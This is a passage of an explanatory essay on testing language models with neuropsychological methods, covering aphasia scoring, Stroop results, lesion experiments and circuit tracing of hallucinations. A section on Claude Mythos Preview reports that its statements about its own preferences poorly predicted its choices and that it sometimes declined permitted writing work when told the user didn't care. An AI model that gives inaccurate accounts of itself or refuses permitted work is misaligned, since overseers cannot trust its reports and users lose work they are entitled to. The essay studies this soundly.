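Roll and colleagues conclude that the automated scoring is about as reliable as expert scoring, which is true only because the experts agreed so little. Inappropriate repetition, for example, appeared in 34% of samples. If two experts each marked it that often, with a kappa of 0.286, the second would mark only about 53% of the samples the first had marked, compared with 34% by chance. Gemini also had an easier comparison, because it was compared with a majority verdict, which is usually more consistent than one person's opinion.

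The figures also depend heavily on how one averages the 19 signs. If every sign counts equally, Gemini scores 0.794 and the experts 0.061, because some signs never occurred in the sample, and Gemini gets full credit for never reporting them while the experts get none. The researchers rightly preferred to weight each sign by how often it occurred.

Even with a low kappa, the battery can show that one kind of damage produces more repetition than another if the marker's mistakes are random, because they will mostly cancel over hundreds of texts. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* uses the battery for comparisons like this. But one marked paragraph isn't enough to diagnose a model. Averaging also can't remove a bias, so if Gemini tends to mistake some ordinary feature of machine-written text for aphasia, a larger sample will repeat the error.

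### Naming colours in long lists

The Stroop task, a test of attention, has given clearer results. People see the names of colours printed in a different colour, such as "red" in blue ink, and have to name the ink colour. This takes effort because reading is automatic. The BMJ study included a short version, and only ChatGPT-4o passed the mismatched part.

In 2026 Suketu Patel, Hongbin Wang and Jin Fan published a much more thorough version in PNAS Nexus. They showed GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet pictures of lists of up to 40 words and asked them either to read the words or to name the colours. GPT-4o, which had passed the BMJ's short test, named 91% of mismatched colours correctly in lists of five words, 57% in lists of ten and 15% in lists of forty, according to PNAS Nexus' *AI fails classic attention test*. Claude was stable up to 20 words but fell to 24% at 40. TechRadar's *AIs like ChatGPT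 fall apart in classic 'Stroop' psychological test* reports that people stay about 95% accurate even in tests that last up to an hour.

The study's control conditions make it useful. Neuroscience News' *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, which reprints the abstract, reports that the models read the words almost perfectly and named colours accurately when word and colour matched. The second result proves little, since a model can get a matching list right by reading the words. A better control used coloured rows of the letter X, which gave the models no words to read. In Dolan (2026), *Advanced AI models suffer a near-total collapse on classic psychology test*, Patel says accuracy on these rows was nearly perfect. A model that couldn't see the colours, or that lost its place in long lists, would have failed this control too.

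Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers, the networks behind these models, lack "executive control", the ability to hold on to a goal and suppress a habit, which they consider crucial for general AI. The evidence doesn't support so broad a conclusion. Both models are transformers, yet GPT-4o was failing at ten words while Claude was still right 76% of the time at twenty, so something other than the basic architecture matters a good deal. In September 2025 the researchers ran a smaller test of GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro and found only slight improvement. But those models are now old, and Patel told Dolan that models could probably handle longer lists with more training data, though he would regard that as skill at one task, not general control.

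Some evidence points the other way. People do better on a conflicting item if the previous item also contained a conflict, which psychologists treat as a sign of control. *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* found the same pattern in 12 of 13 models that process pictures and text. The exception was the best performer, which may have had no room to improve.

Psychologists are not sure what the Stroop task measures, even in people. *Speed and Lateral Inhibition of Stimulus Processing Contribute to Individual Differences* attributes part of the variation between people to how they process words and colours before executive control is involved. In *Working memory supports rapid talker and accent accommodation*, people's scores on a Stroop test were unrelated to their scores on the Trail Making Test, a fuller version of the numbers-and-letters task that the chatbots failed. If the two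 tests measure different things in people, a model that fails both may not have a single underlying deficit.

GPT-5 can avoid the problem by writing a program that reads the colours, and then it makes no mistakes. Patel compares this to a person who blurs their vision to keep from reading the words. The program works for an engineer who needs the colours, but a researcher studying interference has to stop the model from using one. A score is hard to interpret unless the report states which tools the model had.

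### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

Kelly and colleagues tested reliability as well as accuracy. Their exam has 136 groups of questions, each with four versions of one simple task, such as counting objects in a picture. Each model answered every question six times. The strictest score is the chance that a model gets all four versions right on four attempts each, or 16 correct answers out of 16. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the strictest score.

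Some drop is unavoidable. If a model gave the right answer 97% of the time and its mistakes fell at random, it would get 16 in a row only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because the mistakes cluster on particular questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Giving a test only once can't show whether a model always fails a question, which looks like a deficit, or sometimes fails it, which looks like unreliability.

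These deficits are often narrow. In most groups where a leading model made mistakes, it only ever got one question wrong. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, with 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts, while the other three versions produced only 11 wrong answers combined. "Impaired spatial reasoning" would therefore be the wrong diagnosis. A battery with one spatial item, as clinical batteries often have, could have made the same models look impaired or healthy, depending on which version it used.

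Errors of visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The two largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). A Claude model assigned the causes, and a Gemini model that repeated the task agreed in 84% of cases (kappa 0.81). Longer reasoning barely improved performance on vision tasks. Turning Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning down from high to low reduced its strict score by 42 points on mathematical and symbolic tasks but by only 3 points on vision tasks.

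The 73% applies to this exam, not to everyday use. Pictures accompany 58% of the questions, and the researchers kept only questions that at least one of their trial models got wrong. *HumanSightBench* (2026) partly addresses this selection problem by arguing that researchers should establish whether a question is easy for people independently of how models do on it. Its 2,876 visual questions still turned out to be hard for models.

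A more serious gap is that nobody measured people's consistency. Four people answered the original version of each question once, and they were right 91% of the time on the questions that stayed in the exam. People who had to answer 16 times in a row would surely make mistakes too. Without a human comparison, it is unclear how much of the models' inconsistency is abnormal.

Models also tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on (a correlation of −0.64 across 19 types). They almost always got logical deduction right, which was the hardest type for people, but did poorly at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people found easy. A neurologist can suspect serious damage when a patient fails an easy item, but the same inference doesn't work for models, because what is easy for people may be hard for a model.

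### Twenty hours with a psychiatrist

A clinical interview has no pass mark, but it relies on what the patient says. In April 2026 Anthropic included one in the system card, or accompanying report, for Claude Mythos Preview. An outside psychiatrist talked with an early version of the model for about 20 hours, using a psychodynamic approach, which looks for unconscious conflicts behind behaviour. The psychiatrist described a "relatively healthy neurotic organization" with no sign of psychosis. The main themes were aloneness, uncertainty about identity and a compulsion to perform.

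The psychiatrist also devised a test that others could repeat, with 75 control prompts and 400 meant to provoke psychological defences such as denial. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers and found defences in 2% of Mythos Preview's and 15% of Claude Opus 4's. This shows a change between versions, at least in the judgement of another Claude model. Anthropic gives no figure for people, so the test doesn't show how either model compares with them.

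Interviews like these are good evidence of how a model talks about itself, which matters to users who will have similar conversations, but much weaker evidence of why it talks that way. Eleos, an outside group that studies AI welfare, also interviewed Mythos Preview and found that the model's statements closely matched a section of Claude's "constitution", the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Training a model to fit that description could produce the same statements whether or not they were accurate.

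Researchers can check some of a model's statements about itself against its behaviour. Eleos found that Mythos Preview was largely consistent about which tasks it said it preferred, but that these reports only weakly predicted which harmless tasks it chose. For example, it claimed to prefer creative and complex tasks but did not choose them over concrete and simple ones. Its behaviour better matched its claim that it did certain tasks only reluctantly, which Eleos tested by asking for upbeat corporate prose. Mythos Preview wrote the prose without protest when instructed to, but often declined if told that the user didn't care whether the work got done.

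A model's account of itself is therefore a reasonable source of hypotheses, as long as someone tests them. Anthropic calls the psychiatric assessment exploratory but still infers from it that Claude probably judges its own behaviour accurately. Eleos's results on task preferences are a reason to doubt that.

### Building a better battery

To test whether a model can read a clock face, a researcher could use fifty clocks with different times, sizes and designs. One picture of a clock at ten past eleven is not enough, because the model may misread only that picture.

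The test pictures should be new, because published tests end up in training data. Anthropic found that this had happened to most of the question-and-answer pairs in CharXiv, a test about reading charts. It rewrote 100 of the questions so that the correct answers changed. Mythos Preview and two competing models scored higher on the new versions than on the originals, so memorised answers had probably not helped them much. All 20 items in the Text Aphasia Battery are public, so it needs a similar check.

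Researchers should also show the model each clock several times. *Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models* describes giving each of its three clinical tests three times to models including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Three trials are better than one, but a model that fails an item 20% of the time will still pass all three about half the time.

Easy control questions help locate the problem. The researcher could ask what colour the clock is, to check that the model has processed the picture, and then ask in words what time it is when the short hand points to three and the long hand to twelve. If the model answers both correctly but misreads the pictures, it probably has trouble seeing where the hands point. A matched task, such as reading a pressure gauge with a similar pointer and markings, can narrow this down further. The gauge has nothing to do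 with time, so a model that misreads both dials has a problem with pointers that isn't specific to clocks.

What counts as normal is still unclear, because there is no obvious group of healthy models to use as controls. But when researchers damage a model themselves, they can keep an undamaged copy as the control and give both the same test.

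## What does deliberately damaging a model reveal?

Researchers who have a model's weights can choose which parts to damage, which neurologists can't do with their patients' brains. Their experiments have shown that some parts of a language model matter far more for one kind of task than for others. The evidence that damaged models fail in the same way as patients with brain damage is much weaker.

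### A lesion experiment, step by step

The usual design starts with a localiser, a pair of tasks that differ mainly in the ability under study. Neuroscientists find a person's language regions by comparing brain activity during ordinary sentences with activity during strings of made-up words. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did the same with 18 language models. They gave each model 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, all 12 words long, and recorded the activation of every unit in each layer's output. They ranked the units by how much more strongly they responded to sentences than to made-up words, and treated the top 1% as the model's language units. In a model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer, that is about 1,300 of 131,072 units.

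Next they switched off the language units in ten models and tested the damaged models on grammar and general language understanding. As a control, they switched off the same number of units chosen at random from the rest of the model, using three different random selections. The control was needed to tell whether any drop in scores came from losing the language units in particular or would have followed from losing any 1,300 units.

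Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral 7B normally continues "jumps over the lazy dog". It still did so with random units switched off, but with its language units switched off, it produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". Across the ten models, switching off 0.125% of the units had a large effect on test scores (0.8 standard deviations) if they were language units and a small effect (0.1) if they were random.

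The last step is to test other abilities, but the experiment couldn't test them separately from language. A neuropsychologist can give a patient without language a puzzle made of pictures, but a text-only model receives every task in words. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language units can't understand the question, so it fails at everything. They showed that language tasks depend on these units, but not that any other ability can survive without them.

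They also tried localisers for two other abilities. They compared hard sums with easy ones to find units for reasoning, and stories about people with false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs to find units for social understanding. Damaging these units had the expected selective effect in only three of ten models for reasoning and four of ten for social understanding.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested these two localisers on 16 models and, as a control, also removed the units with the lowest activation during the task. Removing the localisers' top 1% of units did not do significantly more harm than removing random ones. On one mathematics test, removing the least active units did more harm than removing the most active. Units from the arithmetic localiser mattered more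 for social reasoning than units from the social localiser did.

A localiser finds units that are active during a task, but as with brain scans, this doesn't show that the task requires them. "Lowest activation" may also mislead, because activations can be negative, and a strongly negative value can carry as much information as a strongly positive one. The social localiser used only ten stories of each kind, so it may have picked the wrong units.

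### Zeroing weights and disturbing activations

Researchers can damage a model by changing its weights or by interfering with its activations while it runs. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2 and 3, multiplies them by weights of 0.5 and 1, and adds the results to get an activation of 4. If a researcher sets the weight of 0.5 to zero, the activation falls to 3, and the unit ignores its first input until someone restores the weight. If the researcher instead sets the activation to zero, the unit contributes nothing, whatever its inputs are. The weights stay intact, so the model works normally again as soon as the researcher stops interfering.

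Setting a unit's activation to zero can disrupt a model even if the unit carried no useful information. If the activation normally stays between 9 and 11, the later layers never received a zero from that unit in training and may malfunction when they do. A less disruptive method sets the activation to its usual average, 10, which removes the information but keeps the value in its normal range. Another method replaces the activation with the one the unit had for a different input.

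Copying in an activation from another problem can add information as well as remove it. If that problem has a different answer, the new value may push the model towards that answer. This is more like giving a patient a misleading hint than like a stroke, though a wrong answer still shows that the unit carries information about the problem.

### Four kinds of task in six large models

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) used such copying to look for separate systems in six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They collected 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. In the human brain, each domain relies on a different network.

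Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For every neuron in part of each layer, the researchers estimated how much the answer would change if the neuron's activation came from the other problem in the pair. For each task, they selected the 0.1% of neurons with the largest estimated effects. To test the estimates, they replaced those neurons' activations while the model did each of the other 45 tasks.

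Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the neurons came from a task in the same domain and by 2.5% when they came from a different domain.

| Source of the disturbed neurons | Loss of accuracy in the same domain | Loss in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

This is a double dissociation because disturbing the language neurons harmed language and spared reasoning, while disturbing the formal reasoning neurons did the opposite. The pattern held in all six models. Han and colleagues also got similar results with zeros or average values, so the misleading-hint problem probably does not explain the dissociation.

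The headline figure of 25.9% is an average over pairs of tasks, which gives more weight to domains with more tasks. The plain average of the four same-domain losses in the table is lower, at about 19%. Some tasks in a domain are also closely related, such as arithmetic problems in different formats, and would be expected to share neurons. The effect for social reasoning is modest.

"Modular" may also overstate the separation the researchers found. The top neurons for two tasks overlapped by 12.9% on average within a domain and 3.0% across domains. Two random sets of that size would overlap by less than 0.1%, so even tasks in different domains shared far more neurons than expected by chance. Opposite deficits can also arise in a system without separate modules, as they did in Plaut's reading network.

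One control makes it less likely that the groups only reflect vocabulary. Social tasks mention people and feelings, while physical tasks mention objects and materials, so a model could use different neurons for them without reasoning. Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, an old model that has learned these words but did no better than chance on the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else but not the three kinds of reasoning from one another.

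These models could still reason after damage to their language neurons, while the models in AlKhamissi and colleagues' experiment could do nothing, but the two groups damaged different things. Each layer of a language model adds its results to a running total that passes to the next layer. AlKhamissi and colleagues switched off units at the output of a layer, which wipes out entries in that total, including everything that earlier layers had put there. Han's team disturbed only the contributions of individual neurons, and a smaller share of the total (0.1%, compared with 1%).

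The two experiments also used different definitions of "language". One compared sentences with non-words, which picks out whatever in a model responds to meaningful text. The other compared "the key is" with "the keys are", which picks out something closer to grammar, and the damaged models made grammatical errors while mostly reasoning correctly. Neither experiment shows whether a language model could reason with no language at all.

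### Damaging the parts most tied to aphasia

Other researchers have started from patients' speech. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares two related models. OLMo is an ordinary "dense" model, which uses all its weights for every word. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its 16 layers contains 64 small networks called experts, and a router selects eight of them for each word.

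The researchers trained copies of both models on transcripts from people with aphasia, using 313 samples for Broca's aphasia and 63 for Wernicke's. They ranked the components by how heavily this training involved them, then damaged those at the top of each ranking, up to 2% of all components (about 20 of the 1,024 experts in OLMoE). They compared silencing components, by setting their output to zero, with scrambling them, by overwriting their weights with random numbers.

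The researchers tested the scrambled models on a text-only version of the Western Aphasia Battery, a standard clinical test scored out of 100. Damage to the aphasia-linked components lowered the score more than random damage of the same size. In OLMoE, damage to the Wernicke components lowered the score faster than damage to the Broca components, while in OLMo, the dense model, the scores for the two kinds of damage ended up similar. When the researchers asked "How are you today?", OLMoE with Broca damage answered only "Yes", and OLMo with Wernicke damage answered "You are not an AI model."

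The clinical cutoff adds little. A score below 93.8 counts as aphasia, and the intact models scored only 94.0 to 94.8, so almost any damage would push a model below the cutoff. The comparison with random damage is more informative but too easy to pass. The ranking favours components with large weights and strong training signals, and those may be important for any kind of text. A tougher control would be to train a copy on cookery recipes, damage the 2% of components most involved in that task, and see whether the score fell as far.

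Training a model on transcripts from patients with aphasia shows which components change as it learns to imitate their language, but those may not be the components whose loss would make it write that way.

### Do damaged models make patients' mistakes?

Two groups studied deliberately damaged language models in 2026 and reached conclusions that look opposed. Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*, reported that the models' errors could be mapped to the correct locations in patients' brains. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reported that the models' symptoms were largely unlike those of patients.

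Fridriksson's team had a database of 410 stroke patients, of whom 214 had usable data for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion. They used these data to build a statistical model that predicted the amount of damage in each of 24 brain regions from the proportions of different errors. They then added random noise to single layers of LLaVA, a 13-billion-weight model that handles pictures and text, and gave it the same tests. The statistical model predicted a brain lesion from each damaged version's errors. The team then found the five patients whose errors were most like that version's and checked whether their real lesions resembled the prediction more than the lesions of five random patients did.

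The correlation between predicted and real lesions rose in 67.1% of 1,987 versions for naming and 68.3% of 2,228 for sentence completion, where 50% would be chance. The average increase was small, at 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion. The very low p-values also depend on counting thousands of versions of one model as independent evidence. Two of the researchers part-own companies that hold patents on the technique.

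A more basic problem is that the language model may contribute very little to this result. A random number generator could produce a set of errors that happened to include many semantic ones, such as "goat" for "sheep". The statistical model, having learned from patients, would predict the kind of lesion that goes with semantic errors. The five closest patients would also make many semantic errors and tend to have that kind of lesion, so the match would beat chance with no language model involved. Ruling this out would require showing that LLaVA's errors produce better matches than randomly generated ones.

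Fridriksson and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. In their damaged model, as in people, semantic errors predicted damage in one set of brain pathways and sound-based errors predicted damage in another. They accept that this division may come from the patients' data. They did show, more modestly, that the damaged model's error proportions fell within the human range.

*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* directly compares the symptoms of damaged models with those of people with aphasia. The researchers set some or all of the weights to zero in one component of one layer at a time, in five text-only models with about a billion weights each. They used the Text Aphasia Battery to score 112,426 model outputs and 6,000 samples of human speech, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia. The human samples more often had unclear meaning (45.2%, against 14.4% of model outputs)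 and trouble finding words (22.2% against 0.3%). Repetitive loops were more common in the models, appearing in 43.4% of their outputs and 10.9% of the human samples.

Symptoms also combined differently in damaged models than in people. In a smaller set that speech-language pathologists had marked, 50 of 306 human samples fitted a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 from damaged models did. The researchers had the models always choose the most probable next word, which encourages repetition and may explain some of the looping. When they added some randomness, the combinations of symptoms changed.

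| | Fridriksson and colleagues | *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One, with 13 billion weights | Five, with about 1 billion weights each |
| Damage | Noise in part of a layer | Zeros in part or all of one component |
| Test | Naming pictures and completing sentences, mostly in one word | 20 written prompts, some needing several sentences |
| Scoring | One label per answer, from six types of error | Up to 19 symptoms per answer |
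| Comparison | Lesions of the five most similar patients | How often symptoms occur and combine |

These results are compatible. A damaged model can resemble one patient more than the others without closely resembling any of them. The naming test also can't reveal repetitive loops, the most common symptom in the other study, because each answer is a single word. Both groups found important differences between the models and people, and Fridriksson and colleagues report that their model made far fewer sound-based errors than patients do. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* acknowledges that the effects of some lesions resemble some types of aphasia if one looks for the best matches.

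The two groups disagree mainly about interpretation. Fridriksson's team want to use human lesions as "ground truth" for judging which parts of a model matter. The other group conclude that aphasia symptoms depend on the particular way the human brain is organised. If so, a patient is a poor standard for a language model. Giving both tests to the same damaged models would help narrow the disagreement.

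### Matching 278 patients

*Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (Yang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) went further and tried to match individual patients. The researchers again used LLaVA and gave it a standard naming test of 175 pictures. They varied the layer, the share of units damaged and the strength of the noise, which gave 4,000 settings. They ran each setting with 50 random choices of units and noise, making 200,000 damaged versions.

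For 97.8% of the 278 patients, at least one damaged version of the model matched the patient on six of seven response types, to within the amount scores normally vary when people retake the test. But the researchers made 200,000 attempts per patient, so some of these matches could be due to chance. When they fixed the best setting for each patient and took the typical result over the 50 random choices, the figure fell to 55.8%.

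A separate check better shows how much the model itself contributes. The researchers drew only five versions of the model at random for each patient and found a match for 34.9% of patients. They also built artificial profiles by drawing each response type separately, which kept the usual range of each type but removed the correlations between them. Five of these profiles matched 25.8% of patients. So the model's errors occur together somewhat as patients' errors do, but much of the success comes from plausible values for each response type and many tries.

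The damaged model was particularly poor at reproducing formal errors, in which the patient says a real word that sounds like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat". Patients who mainly made formal errors did so on about 38% of pictures, while the model's rate peaked at about 3.5%, averaged over layers. A model can therefore match a patient on six of the seven error types and still fail to reproduce the patient's most characteristic error.

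The kind of damage also affected how well the models matched patients. In an earlier comparison with 81 patients, noise matched 36.5% of them on all seven response types, while two methods of setting weights to zero matched 26.5% and 6.7%. Yang and colleagues describe the difference between the two zeroing methods as mainly computational, since both silence the chosen units completely. If so, the fourfold difference in their results is hard to explain, and is a reason to be wary of other, smaller differences in such studies.

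The researchers prefer noise because it resembles partial damage to brain tissue, but their noise is stronger than that suggests. They multiply each affected weight by 1 plus a random number with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0. About 18% of the affected weights change sign at the weakest level and about 31% at the strongest, so that a connection that used to excite a unit now inhibits it. This fits poorly with subtractivity, the assumption that damage removes parts of a system without adding new ones. The noise may imitate patients' scores better than setting weights to zero does, but reveal less about how the intact model works.

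A later study by an overlapping group, *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients — and Where They Don't* (Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues, 2026), compared damaged LLaVA models with 88 patients, picture by picture, to test whether the same pictures were difficult for both. The researchers reasoned that LLaVA chooses between words by meaning but has no stage for assembling speech sounds. They therefore expected it to make semantic errors on the same pictures as patients, but not formal errors or neologisms, which are invented words unlike the target.

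The results roughly matched the prediction. For six of eight response types, the pictures that most often produced a given type of response in patients also tended to do so in the model, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The correlations for the other two types, formal errors and neologisms, were 0.11 and 0.08, and neither was significant. This design is stronger than searching for a match because the researchers derived a prediction that could have failed.

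Dependence on speech sounds does not cleanly separate the error types that matched from those that did not. Nonwords that sound like the target also depend on speech sounds, yet they were among the six types that matched. For formal errors, the correlation reached 0.27 when the researchers damaged the most favourable of 40 layers. Because that layer was picked from so many, the result may be partly luck, but it is as large as the correlations of 0.21 to 0.27 that they count as agreement for correct answers in four other models.

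Shared difficulty is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. "Stethoscope" is hard for patients and for the model, perhaps only because it is a rare word. And if failures to respond are excluded, the patients' most common type of error did not match the model's on any picture. The damaged model often failed on the same pictures as patients but made different types of errors, which fits both of the apparently opposed results from earlier in the year.

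### Resemblance without damage

In all these comparisons with patients, researchers damage the model experimentally, but they relate the results to patients by resemblance. Watanabe and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Large Language Model with Aphasia*, relied on resemblance alone. They noticed that chatbots can be fluent but wrong, much like people with receptive aphasia, who speak easily but have trouble understanding, and asked whether the internal activity was similar too.

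Researchers treated the activity of a brain or a language model as a system that moves between a limited number of states. They measured how often it changed state and how long it stayed in each one. In patients with receptive aphasia, both measures were polarised, with many high and low values and fewer in between. In patients who mainly had trouble producing speech, the values were spread more evenly. Four intact language models, including GPT-2 and Llama 3.1, had strongly polarised values, like the patients with receptive aphasia.

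The finding could suggest a hypothesis, but it doesn't show that polarised activity causes confident errors in either case, because many different systems can produce the same statistical pattern. To test the hypothesis, researchers would have to make a model's activity less polarised and see whether it made fewer confident errors. They would also have to check that an equally large but unrelated change did not have the same effect.

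### When the damage does nothing

Damaging a model can mislead researchers, because the model may do well without a part it normally uses. Suppose that removing component A lowers a model's test score by one point, removing B lowers it by one point, and removing both lowers it by forty. Each component can evidently compensate for the loss of the other, so someone who removed them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered much.

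Researchers seem especially likely to make this mistake with larger models. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reports that damaging a single layer produced no detectable symptoms in a model with 7 billion weights, but many in models with 1 billion. Damaging several layers at once did produce symptoms. Setting a quarter of the weights in one type of component to zero across those layers caused repetitive loops in 41% of answers, compared with 2% for another type of component.

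Training also affects how well a model withstands damage. Among the small models, versions trained to follow instructions had 81% fewer symptoms than versions without that training, though the symptoms they did have were similar. So the same lesion can have much milder effects in one model than in a closely related one.

A null result may also come from an insensitive test. Fridriksson and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models kept their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, after losing 40% of their layers. But the models got steadily worse at predicting the next word as they lost layers, so the missing layers were doing something the exam didn't measure.

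Lesions of the same size can differ in severity, which complicates the comparison with random damage. If a researcher removes 1,000 units that are active in every task, the model will do worse than after losing 1,000 random ones, regardless of which ability the localiser was meant to identify. Better controls match the overall harm as well as the number of units. For example, a researcher could increase the random damage until it reduced general performance as much as the targeted lesion did, then check whether the targeted lesion still harmed the target ability more. It also helps to repeat the experiment with lesions of several sizes, as Han and colleagues did with 0.05% to 5% of neurons.

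### The Donkey Kong transistor

The best-known warning about lesion experiments is *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017), which applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor that engineers understand completely. Jonas and Kording removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

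Removing some transistors made no difference, removing others stopped all three games, and removing a few stopped only one game. The transistors carry out simple operations, such as adding two digits, and one game happened to depend on an operation that the others could do without. It would therefore be wrong to call a transistor that was necessary only for Donkey Kong a "Donkey Kong transistor", as the usual logic would.

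Unlike strokes, model lesions are exact, reversible and repeatable. A researcher knows which weights have changed, can restore them to check that the ability returns, and can repeat the experiment with fifty different random choices. Repeating it on other models can also test universality, the assumption that different minds are organized in the same way, which neuropsychologists mostly have to take for granted. Results so far are mixed. Han and colleagues found a fairly consistent pattern of deficits across six models, but AlKhamissi and colleagues found selective reasoning units in only three of ten.

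Jonas and Kording's lesions were also exact, reversible and repeatable, but they still suggested a false account of the chip. Researchers can know exactly where the damage is without knowing what the damaged part was doing.

A better reply is that the chip is a poor analogy for a language model. Jonas and Kording damaged a general-purpose chip and left the game's code alone, but everything specific to Donkey Kong is in that code. A language model's learned abilities are in its weights, so damaging the weights could in principle disrupt something specific to arithmetic or grammar. It might not, because a model may also build many abilities from the same simple operations.

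Testing more tasks can help separate these possibilities. A real Donkey Kong transistor should matter for other games with ladders to climb and barrels to jump, but not for unrelated games. Three games are too few to check this. Han and colleagues made a comparable check with 46 tasks. Neurons chosen using one task also affected others in the same domain, so they are unlikely to be quirks of a single task. But they could still be doing something much simpler than "formal reasoning", such as keeping track of digits and symbols, which arithmetic, logic and computer code all need.

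## Can a failure be traced to a cause inside the model?

In a lesion study, researchers damage a working model, but engineers usually start with a model that already fails, and the cause could be anywhere among its billions of weights. Since 2025, researchers have traced a few failures to particular patterns of activation. In the best-studied case, they can produce or prevent the failure by choice.

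### What would count as a cause

Suppose a chatbot invents book titles, and a researcher notices that a certain pattern of activation, F, is strong whenever it does. F could be the cause, a by-product, or just a sign that the conversation is about books. To call F the cause, the researcher should show that F appears before the invented title, that suppressing F stops the inventions, and that adding F to a conversation the chatbot would have handled properly produces them. Suppressing F should also leave the chatbot's other abilities intact, because crude interference can remove any failure, for example by reducing all the chatbot's output to gibberish.

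As with lesions, each intervention needs a control, such as suppressing a random pattern of the same size. The strength of the intervention also matters. If F normally has a strength of 2 when the chatbot invents a title, the researcher may have to raise it to 20 to make the chatbot invent something elsewhere. That would show that F can cause inventions at 20, but F may not have caused the original one at 2.

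### The tools

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that learns to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether the model's next answer will be false. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it.

Single units are poor candidates for F, because each one usually takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activations of a layer as a sum of entries from a large dictionary:

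activations ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed pattern across the layer, called a feature, and each a is that feature's current strength. Training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero, so only a small share of the dictionary is in use for any one word. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts in which it is strongest, so the name is an interpretation and can be wrong.

Once researchers have found a feature, they can steer the model by adding a multiple of that feature to the activations, or subtracting one, while the model runs. They can also give the same prompts to a model before and after some training and rank the features by how much their average strength changed.

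Circuit tracing goes further by mapping how features affect one another. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built a partial copy of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku out of 30 million features. For each prompt they studied, they graphed which features strengthened or weakened others on the way to the answer. Because the copy is imperfect, each graph is only a hypothesis, which they tested by changing features in the real model. For example, in the graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", features for Texas contributed to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

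### Why Claude invented a paper

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays, and it replied that it could find no record of a sports figure with that name. The graph suggested that a group of "can't answer" features is active by default whenever the model replies to a user. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known answer" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers "basketball". Batkin's name doesn't activate the "known answer" features, but when the researchers activated them artificially, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess.

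They also studied a failure that they had not induced. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan. Apparently the name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default of declining to answer, even though it could not recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. When asked about Josh Batson, one of the researchers on the study, the model said it could not name a paper. The features were inactive in that case, and the researchers had not intervened.

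This case meets the first three requirements well. The features were active as the model began its answer, suppressing them stopped the model from inventing an answer, and adding them made it invent answers about Batkin and Batson. But suppressing them in the question about Jordan sometimes made the model respond with words such as "Hypothetical", so using suppression as a repair would also lose some correct answers.

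Activating the features for unfamiliar names was not enough to make the model refuse the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the natural activations, and Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they had found only part of the mechanism.

They had some independent support from earlier work by Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), who used sparse autoencoders to find features that detect whether a model recognises a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, they report that steering with these features could make a model refuse questions about people it knew or invent facts about people it didn't.

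But this mechanism can't explain every hallucination. The museum chatbot that had learned a misprinted date would still give the wrong answer even if its "known answer" features worked perfectly.

### A narrow lesson that spreads

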